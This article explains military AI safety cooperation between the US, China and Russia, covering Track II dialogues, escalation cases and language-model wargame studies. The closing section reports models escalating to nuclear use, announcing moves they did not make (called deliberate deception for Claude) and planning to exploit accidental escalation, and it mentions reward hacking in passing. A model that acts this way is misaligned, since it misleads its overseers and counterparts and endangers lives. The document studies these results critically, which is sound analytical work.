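# Military cooperation on AI safety between rival great powers

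## What is military cooperation on AI safety?

Military cooperation on AI safety is work that rival armed forces or their governments do together to keep artificial intelligence in weapons and command systems from causing harm that neither side wants. It can range from agreeing on a list of definitions to promising that no machine will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The rivals that matter most are the United States, China and Russia, which all have nuclear weapons and are putting AI into their forces. A fault or misunderstanding involving one country's system could pull another into a war.

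In this setting, a military AI system is safe if it does what its commanders intend, and if people can notice and stop it when it does not. This meaning is narrow, so a missile that kills can still count as safe. Reliability, which is easier to measure, is how often a system performs as specified under stated conditions, for instance how often image-recognition software tells a tank from a lorry in fog. Armed forces measure this through testing and evaluation, the trials and analysis they use to decide whether a system is fit for use. A reliable system can still be unsafe. For example, a drone may meet its specification in every trial, yet nobody can call it back once the situation on the ground has changed.

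An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions to a human commander, who is free to ignore it. The usual demand for both is human control, meaning that a person with enough information, time and authority makes the decision or can stop it. Governments disagree about how much human control is enough.

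Rivals hope mainly to avoid escalation. In accidental escalation, a conflict starts or widens because of an event that nobody ordered, such as a malfunction in an air-defence battery. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately but crosses a line that it did not know the other side had drawn.

Much military AI is more mundane than autonomous weapons. In a chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, describes American and Chinese software that processes intelligence faster, drones and other unmanned systems that need less steering, and tools that shorten the time between spotting a target and firing on it. At higher levels of command, programs merge reports from many sources, advise commanders and help them allocate firepower. Governments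 can also use AI-enabled platforms to deliver cyber weapons, according to Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*. Public evidence on Russia is thinner and older. In a 2020 article for CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University), the analysts Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania wrote that Russia had taken unmanned and potentially autonomous weapons to the battlefield in Syria and planned to field Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone able to navigate on its own, by 2027.

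### How it differs from arms control and from work among allies

Arms control caps, cuts or bans weapons, and it usually needs some way of counting them. Cooperation on AI safety leaves the size of each arsenal unchanged. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) notes that during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow practised arms control on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, and at times also cooperated simply to avoid miscalculation, as in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Diplomats call many of these cooperative steps confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary and make intentions clearer without limiting forces. Examples include hotlines and advance notice of missile tests.

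The boundary with arms control is blurry in places. A pledge to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons doesn't remove any warheads, but it restricts what a government may do with them. Some advocates want to keep cooperation well away from arms control. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that official US–China talks should remain a modest exchange of technical best practices, with nothing to negotiate and no resemblance to an arms-control deal.

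Work among allies also differs because allies expect to fight on the same side, so each gains when the other's systems improve, and they have less to fear from trading software or test results. Rivals have to consider how the other side could use anything it learns. Imbrie and Kania point out in the CSET article that militaries tend to judge one another by the worst case, and they advise Americans who join talks with rivals to watch for espionage and unwanted transfers of technology. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in one US–China dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest because mutual trust does not exist. The agenda is therefore short and consists largely of things both sides fear.

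### From an article in 2018 to a policy brief in 2019

Kania made an early case for military cooperation on AI safety in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, published in Defense One in April 2018. She argued that AI is a collection of techniques, not a weapon. Private firms do most of the development, much of it openly, and the Islamic State group was already flying cheap commercial drones. She therefore doubted that traditional arms control would work. Twenty-six states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but she thought it unlikely that any major military would accept limits on such a fast-moving technology, and she expected any agreement to be hard to verify.

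Kania based her alternative on a basic commitment to strategic stability (roughly, a condition in which no nuclear power sees a reason to strike first), which she believed Washington, Beijing and Moscow still shared. AI systems were brittle and easy to hack or fool, so they could cause accidents that would threaten all three. She suggested that major militaries commit to certain standards of testing and build in fail-safes, or "circuit breakers". Her precedent was the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents the unauthorised arming or launch of a nuclear weapon. The United States developed these locks during the Cold War and, according to Kania, later shared the technology openly. She and Imbrie afterwards wrote, more cautiously, that Washington had offered to share it.

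In December 2019 CSET published the fuller version, a policy brief titled *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. In it, Imbrie and Kania said cooperation should aim to prevent or correct misperceptions, make policies and capabilities more transparent, and help safeguard against inadvertent escalation. They worried most that a military seeking an edge might rush unsafe or untested systems into service, where different countries' systems might interact in ways nobody had predicted.

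The measures they recommend, which they also set out in the CSET article, run roughly from easy to hard:

- common definitions of core concepts;
- more openness about what shapes each side's design, development and deployment of military AI;
- joint reviews of existing research, and joint work on selected topics such as how to verify and validate the systems in autonomous vehicles;
- Track II dialogues, in which unofficial experts, often former officials, talk and then pass their results to governments, and "Track 1.5" dialogues, which mix officials with outside experts. Both could take up technical faults such as reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing its task;
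- shared methods of testing and evaluation, which could in time become a subject for talks between the militaries themselves;
- a place for AI safety in existing US–China and US–Russia talks on cyber security, nuclear issues and strategic stability;
- if the early steps go well, channels for sharing research that makes unintended use less likely, for example on fail-safe mechanisms or on algorithms that supervise other algorithms.

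*AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)* (Gupta, 2020), which summarizes the brief for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, mentions a few more ways to cooperate. Each side could translate the other's work. Governments could borrow from the Open Skies Treaty, whose members allow one another unarmed observation flights over their territory. They could also compare how they weigh false positives against false negatives. A military that greatly fears missing an attack will tolerate many false alarms, and it would help its rival to know that before a crisis.

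Imbrie and Kania acknowledged that collaboration to prevent accidents may also make machine learning more reliable, which would let a competitor field AI-enabled weapons sooner and use them more effectively. The size of this drawback depends a good deal on whether the competitor would otherwise have held back an unreliable system. The brief does not address how much each country cares about safety when it fields weapons, which Imbrie and Kania considered beyond its scope.

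They also complained that no single office in the US government seemed to keep track of the unofficial talks with rivals, so officials might not know what the experts had already worked out.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

By the time the brief appeared, one Track II dialogue had already started. In July 2019 the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing, held a session on AI at an international forum. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, then approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister about a bilateral dialogue on AI and national security, and the two teams first met that October. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described these events at a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). At the same webinar, Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue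 for Brookings, said it was a response to loud talk of an arms race, very low trust, and how little the two countries communicated about AI. He also hoped that norms would spread from the two leading powers to other countries, as he thought they had in nuclear non-proliferation.

Xiao and colleagues report that the teams had met 14 times by June 2026. They meet in neutral countries, though they met online during the pandemic, and the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have provided the funding, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Russia is not part of the two-country project.

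Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, heads the American team. Nearly 40 people attended the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) lists among them Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Tucker Hamilton, who used to run AI testing and operations for the US Air Force; and Michael Sellitto, a policy director at the AI company Anthropic. The topics have widened along with the guest list, and much of the discussion is no longer specifically military. In the early years the experts discussed topics such as target identification, training data and compliance with international law. In Dubai in November 2025 they worked on a scheme for ranking AI risks, on "loss of control" and on AI in the nuclear domain, according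 to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The Munich round of February 2026 covered misuse by non-state actors, as Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026) reports.

Participants at the Brookings webinar said they published nothing for the first few years, which reduced the pressure on them. Before the early rounds, each side circulated memos, including one on how it understood the ways AI can fail. Meserole thought the memos were among the most useful things they did. If each side believes that the other is blind to the dangers and will cut corners, it has a reason to cut corners itself, and a written account of how the other side understands those dangers weakens that reason.

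They also play through crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident, without revealing whether the country at fault is meant to be China or the United States. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between their choices showed what each side feared most.

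The most visible product is a glossary, which the teams published in August 2024. Its first entries included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". The teams set the two governments' published definitions side by side instead of trying to agree on one. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, explains the need for this in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. He recalls that in Track II talks with Chinese experts, the two sides were "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in print.

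Ideas from such meetings reach governments mostly through the people who attend. Former officials on the American side know their successors, and CISS does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. Shanahan's group, whose organisers DefenseScoop does not name, met Pentagon officials before its session in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. Governments can pick up an idea or disown it. In the Brookings conversation, Edelman counts this deniability as a main attraction of such meetings, along with the time they allow, since officials seldom have a hundred hours to spend on one question.

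Any effect on policy is harder to establish. By the spring of 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle that November. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, credits the glossary for their endorsement. One of Shanahan's colleagues believes that AI would not have reached the agenda of the 2023 Biden–Xi summit without Track II. The order of events fits these claims, but the people making them took part in the talks or paid for them. Xiao was more reserved at the webinar. She said that the experts had built understanding among themselves, but that tension between the two governments had limited their progress and each new round of sanctions made meetings harder.

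### The forms cooperation can take

Proposals for cooperation among the three powers fall into three groups. Communication covers hotlines, expert talks and ways of telling a rival about an accident. Xiao (2026), for example, proposes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the Chinese and US governments name emergency contact points for AI. Limits on use are promises not to let AI do certain things, such as decide to fire a nuclear weapon. Shared safety practice means common standards for testing systems, building in fail-safes and investigating accidents. It requires more trust than a hotline does, because a military that compares test methods with a rival has to reveal something about how its own systems fail.

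## How could a failure of military AI start or widen a war?

A fault in a weapon can start a war only if people on the other side notice what has happened, decide what it means and respond. Somebody could still stop the escalation at each step, but there are at least five ways this could fail to happen. Most of the well-documented cases involve older automation, which follows rules written by engineers, rather than AI that has learned from data. They are still useful because investigators had time to work out what the machines displayed and what people did about it.

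### A malfunction taken for an order

In the simplest case, a system fires, moves or attacks without orders, and the rival believes that a government ordered it to. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings scholar who has taken part in the dialogue with Tsinghua, makes this point about cyber weapons in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be hacked, and the country it hits might struggle to tell an accident from an attack its rival ordered.

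During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software tracks and classifies objects in the air, and can either recommend a shot to the crew or fire without waiting for them.

On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its speed and angle fitted the air-defence software's rule for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the air-defence crew's screen displayed it as one. The crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, thought a missile was heading for them, and fired.

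The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, thought the transponder had probably lost power. It also found that the rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles was very broad, because it had to cover missiles from all over the world, and that the battery had not loaded the codes for a backup identification mode. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor information about the air traffic around them. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board believed that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

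A day later, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a missile radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired and hit the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. Then, on 2 April, Patriot equipment showed an American F/A-18 fighter as an Iraqi ballistic missile, and a battery shot the fighter down. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that nobody meant to fire at that moment. A controller told the battery to ready its launchers, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

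In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification equipment had worked poorly, that units could not share a common picture of the airspace, and that Patriot ran largely automatically and its crews had learned to trust it. The board wanted operators to have more control.

Friendly flights also far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a low error rate could make most alarms false. By the board's count, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the software never missed a real missile and mistook one friendly flight in 2,000 for a missile. It would have raised about 20 false alarms and nine true ones, so a crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong about two times in three. Trials on a test range, where most targets are ones the system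 should fire at, do not reveal this problem.

The 2003 shootings caused no fighting between the allies, who had good reason to accept that they were mistakes. Rivals are less likely to accept that an attack was a mistake. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people, the US government said the crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter. Iran's government insisted that they had shot down the airliner on purpose.

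The operator can stop this kind of accidental escalation by holding fire or recalling the weapon, if the weapon's design allows enough time. If that fails, the government that owns the weapon can quickly admit the fault, and the rival's leaders can wait for an explanation before they retaliate.

### A false warning that people believe

Sometimes the weapons work, but a sensor or a program reports an attack that is not happening, and people act on the report.

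On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. An alarm sounded, and the system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations with Washington were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

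Petrov explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999. He did not think the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the authorities had rushed the new satellite system into service. Independent ground radars showed nothing, although real missiles would still have been below their horizon in the first minutes. He put the odds that the alarm was false at about 50–50.

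No one can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as people often say he did. He could not launch anything himself. His report would have gone to senior officers and then to political leaders, who might also have found a five-missile attack odd, and most of the detail comes from his own recollections years later. The case is better evidence of what allows an officer to doubt a warning. Petrov had some idea of what a real attack would look like, he could consult a second kind of sensor, he knew the weaknesses of the first, and he had a few minutes to decide. A military that automates early warning could unintentionally remove any of these, for example by feeding the satellite and radar data into one program that gives the duty officer a single assessment.

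A false warning leads to war only if nobody stops it, and usually several people could, including the person at the screen, the commander who receives the report, and the leader who would have to give the order. Each is less likely to catch the error if they assume that somebody else has already checked. Even if the leader orders a response deliberately, the escalation is accidental because the attack that prompted it never took place.

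### The Chinese ship in the spring of 2026

War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence publication, states as fact that the United States and China came close to war in spring 2026 because of a false intelligence report that AI had produced. The claim comes from a single article by two CNN reporters, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026). According to the article, during the war with Iran the US military circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and began planning to intercept the ship.

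Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* repeats CNN's account of how the mistake arose. An analyst in special operations command asked a chatbot about some intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. This second use may have mattered as much as the first, because an officer might well have questioned a chatbot's answer, but the report was "formatted like any other", as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* puts it. Officials investigated the report's origin only shortly before the operation, and then called the operation off.

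Some parts of this story have better support than others. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four of CNN's anonymous sources said that the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two of the four said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said that military aircraft were in the air. Only one called the intelligence "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

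None of these accounts includes official confirmation. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the AFP news agency, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, adds little support because it relies on "a public report" and refers only to "potential AI-hallucination".

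Four sources make it believable that an operation was cancelled. The claim that it nearly caused a war rests on one person's judgement of how China would have reacted, and an older incident suggests some caution. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay at sea, the ship docked in Saudi Arabia, where inspectors found none. The Chinese government was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been riskier than an inspection China had agreed to, though it is hard to say by how much.

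According to Israel National News, one of CNN's sources also said that such AI errors had happened before in the intelligence agencies. If so, the number of errors that officials missed would matter more than this single error, but nobody outside government knows how many there were.

### Automated systems that react to each other

Petrov had minutes to think, but people may have no time at all when two automated systems respond to each other. The Straits Times reports an example given by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on a network, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. If the other side's defences are also automatic, the exchange can go through several rounds before anyone has read the first alert.

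Qi (2026) argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that in ordinary combat, too, fighting at machine speed could move beyond commanders' control or "seduce" them into going along with it, so that an isolated incident quickly becomes a confrontation that is hard to contain. There is no well-documented case of this between rival militaries, so people often use the stock market as a comparison, because large numbers of automated systems have interacted there for years.

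In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint reconstruction that September. At 2.32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

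High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This pushed up the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Prices began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

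The selling program followed its owner's instructions, and the traders' software more or less followed theirs. The trouble came from their interaction, so nobody could have found it by testing each program alone. Imbrie and Kania warned of a similar danger, that untested military systems could interact in unexpected ways. Economists still argue about how much the selling program contributed, and American prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating the market that day.

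Such a spiral would be harder to stop or reverse in war than in trading. An exchange sets the rules for everyone who trades on it and can pause them all at once, but no body has that power over the American and Chinese armed forces. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike. But warships and aircraft move slowly, carry few weapons and seldom meet, so they have far fewer chances to react to each other than trading programs do. A spiral is most plausible in cyber operations, electronic jamming and missile defence, where machines already have to act within seconds.

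Such an exchange between the two sides' systems would be accidental escalation, because commanders would have switched the systems on deliberately but neither side would have ordered the fight. A human could do little once it had begun. The useful decisions come earlier, when commanders choose what a system may do without approval, where it may do it, and whether it has to stop after a first response.

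### A cyber intrusion with no clear author or purpose

Unlike a missile, which usually leaves evidence of where it came from, an intruder in a computer network can hide its origin. Defenders who find one have to work out under pressure who sent it and what it is for.

Officials have misjudged who was behind a cyberattack before. In February 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into a series of American military networks, and officials suspected Iraq. Within a few weeks investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them. Capable AI gives more people the means to carry out such intrusions. It also adds a new difficulty, because an autonomous program that chooses its own targets may enter a network that its operators never meant to touch. The government that released it could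 then sincerely but wrongly deny responsibility.

It is hard to tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack, since the access a spy needs to read a network's traffic is often enough to shut the network down later. Some satellites and communications links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an intruder looking for news of troop movements might end up inside a system the defender needs to detect a nuclear attack. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) treats this sort of "entanglement", in which AI-enabled conventional systems create nuclear risks, as one of three broad areas where AI and nuclear weapons meet.

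For a war to follow, the defenders have to find the intrusion, blame the wrong government or assume the worst purpose, and decide that they cannot wait. The last condition is the least likely in peacetime, because an intrusion does not usually destroy anything within minutes and leaders can spend days on the evidence. In a crisis, they might fear that someone was about to blind their early-warning system, and the warning in The Straits Times about having only minutes to decide seems most apt then. On the intruder's side, requiring a person to approve each sensitive target gives that person a chance to stop the operation.

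Escalation is accidental if a government's program strayed into a rival's nuclear network without orders. It is inadvertent if officials ordered what they regarded as routine spying and the other side saw preparation for a first strike.

### Misjudging a rival's unmanned system

Finally, a war could start or widen without any machine malfunctioning. A commander has to guess how a rival's drone will behave and how much the rival would mind losing it, and may get either wrong.

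When a fighter flies close to another aircraft, its pilot can usually expect the other pilot to turn away, answer the radio or at least hold course. A drone that flies itself may do none of these things, or may swerve in a way that looks like an attack. A commander watching it cannot easily tell whether a person or the software chose the manoeuvre, or whether the drone has lost contact with its base. An officer who thinks the drone is attacking may shoot, and a pilot who expects it to give way may fly too close and cause a collision.

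How much a state values a drone is just as uncertain. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said it was in Iranian airspace, while the United States said it was in international airspace. An Iranian general said his forces could have hit a crewed American aircraft nearby, with 35 people aboard, but chose not to. This suggests that Iran saw the drone as the safer target. President Trump still approved air strikes in response. He said he called them off ten minutes before they were due because he was told they might kill 150 people, which he thought was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

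Both governments thought a drone was worth less than a crew, but they still came close to fighting over one. Iran's leaders may have believed that shooting it down would not bring air strikes, which would have been wrong for a few hours. Because Iran fired deliberately, this counts as inadvertent rather than accidental escalation. The commander can prevent such escalation by holding fire, and the drone's owner can prevent it by saying in advance how the aircraft behaves and what would happen if someone destroyed it. Governments are often reluctant to give such clear warnings because a rival would also learn how far it could safely go.

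### Could AI make these errors rarer?

The Global Hawk case also supports a more hopeful view. Nobody died in it, and Trump gave the absence of a crew as his reason for holding back. Something similar happened in March 2023, when a Russian fighter damaged the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing the Americans to bring it down in the water. The United States protested and kept flying drones in the region. By contrast, when a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American EP-3 surveillance aircraft in 2001, the Chinese pilot died and China held the 24 Americans for eleven days. Rivals that watch each other at close range are probably safer using uncrewed aircraft. But commanders may take more risks with uncrewed aircraft, both their own and a rival's.

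AI might also have caught some of the errors that people and older machines made. A program that compared several satellites' views with the position of the sun could have flagged Petrov's alarm as doubtful. One that matched the Tornado's track against the day's flight plans could have warned the Patriot crew.

In late February 2026, during the war with Iran, an American missile hit an Iranian school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, put the deaths at more than 150 and reported that former officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed human error. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, investigators found two main failures, a missed analyst's note and computer systems that did not share their data. Software is good at finding a forgotten note among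 millions of records, and the military hopes AI will close such gaps. The cause is still in dispute, however. The senators' letter, as quoted by Gulf News, mentions public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, apparently the same attack.

Whether AI reduces error overall depends on what it replaces. CNAS argues that the risk from any one use depends on the role humans play, how far the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. By the first two tests, a program that checks a duty officer's conclusion against other data lowers the risk, but the same program would raise it if a military used it to replace the officer or the other sensors. An extra check is also worth little unless it is independent. Two programs that learned from the same data may make the same mistake, and a person who has come to rely on a program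 provides little independent check on it. Defense One (2026) cites Wharton business school research which found that people using chatbots spend less and less time checking the results.

Better military AI can also shift the balance between attack and defence, so an improvement that reassures one government can frighten another. Qi points out that better AI for reconnaissance could help the stronger side find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then fear losing its missiles in a first strike and feel pressure to launch early in a crisis, leaving less time to check whether a warning was real.

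## What do experiments show about AI in a military crisis?

Real cases in which AI misled a military, such as the report about the Chinese ship, are few and hard to check, so researchers have turned to simulations. In most recent simulations, a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, plays or advises a government in an invented crisis. Other experiments test how readily people accept a machine's advice, or what commanders do when some of their forces can fight autonomously.

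### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

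On every turn, each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and privately chose the one it would actually make. Its 30 options ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional attacks, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Both sides moved at the same time. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns.

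In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. In 16, at least one side went as far as threatening cities with nuclear weapons, and he counts three cases of all-out nuclear war. The one exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that gave ground, even when it was losing. Opponents stepped back after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

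GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models. When there was a deadline, it won six out of eight games and reached the nuclear-use level every time. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it weighed the danger of retaliation against "certain strategic defeat" in its written reasoning and chose a nuclear strike.

Payne also compared what the models announced with what they did. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they announced roughly three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude usually kept to its announcements when the stakes were low, but when they were higher, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne regards this as deliberate deception. It is unclear how far the announcements could have deceived other players, because he describes the rules in two ways. In one appendix, players must decide whether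 to trust an announcement before they see the action. In another, they see the announcement only on the following turn, too late to be misled about that action, though it could still affect the announcing player's reputation.

The game also included accidents. Any action at the level of nuclear signalling or above had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was accidental. That side could explain the mistake in a public statement, but Payne quotes several models treating the confusion as an advantage instead. Gemini, for example, planned to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it was.

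### How the rules shaped the results

Payne's scoring favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and enough territory won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. All-out nuclear war meant mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. Payne hid the numbers on the severity scale from the models, but they could see from earlier turns which moves had worked. A model that never conceded anything under these rules may just have been playing to win.

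Some of the briefings also pushed the players toward escalation. In one scenario, Payne told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, the briefing acknowledged the taboo on nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered".

Accidents could only make an action more severe, and they produced two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of these games and tactical strikes in the other. In a forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic counts 46 accidents across the tournament and objects that Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. The critic adds that even the most aggressive model reached the nuclear-use level in at most 11% of its actions, which sounds much less dramatic than 20 games out of 21.

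Payne's label "tactical use" is also too broad. It covers every option from a single tactical strike upwards, including two that are only threats. He mentions just three cases in which a model made such a threat without anyone having used a weapon, so the true number of games with nuclear use is probably not far below 20.

The sample of 21 games is also small. Claude never chose all-out nuclear war in the 14 times it played a side, but a model with a one-in-ten chance of choosing it each time would still avoid it all 14 times in nearly a quarter of cases.

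The change in GPT-5.2 is harder to attribute to the scoring, which favoured escalation in both kinds of game. But Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had different briefings, including the two most frightening ones.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object less to the experiment than to how commentators interpreted it. Analysts use wargames to study human judgement, such as which intelligence players ignore and how a team talks itself into an attack. A game between language models provides data that is useful only for questions about language models.

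Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because they learn from published text, and published nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private, and few strategists have written about how to accept defeat. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as practitioners' judgement and have not tested it.

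### One model, three very different results

Two more studies appeared in August 2026, both of which cast the models as advisers instead of leaders. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI, gave 151 short scenarios to eight American and Chinese models. In about half the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and picked one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The exercise did not reward winning. The researchers varied the country and sometimes added alarming sentences. They gave each model every version five times, in shuffled order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

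The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers to the crisis scenarios, and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a much harsher test, in which nine models advised one side in a board game between two invented countries. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the other side could not retaliate, and the instructions said that the leadership expected to win. The model decided only the last of ten rounds, after nine rounds of escalation. Launching always guaranteed victory, although in one version the model's side was about to win anyway. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition.

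All three experiments tested GPT-5.2. In Payne's games, it reached the nuclear-use level in 9 of the 14 times it played a side. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and it launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs under every condition. These figures measure slightly different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. A model that used one on 2% of turns would use one at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. The remaining differences are large and probably reflect what each researcher asked the model to do. None of the three figures measures how GPT-5.2 would behave in a defence ministry.

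For a military that wants to use such a model, its inconsistency may matter more than its average recommendation. Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others, and for the Chinese model DeepSeek this figure was 42%. A consistent model is not necessarily restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

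The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The alarming sentences had a smaller effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so these figures cannot show whether the models are more warlike than the officials they might advise.

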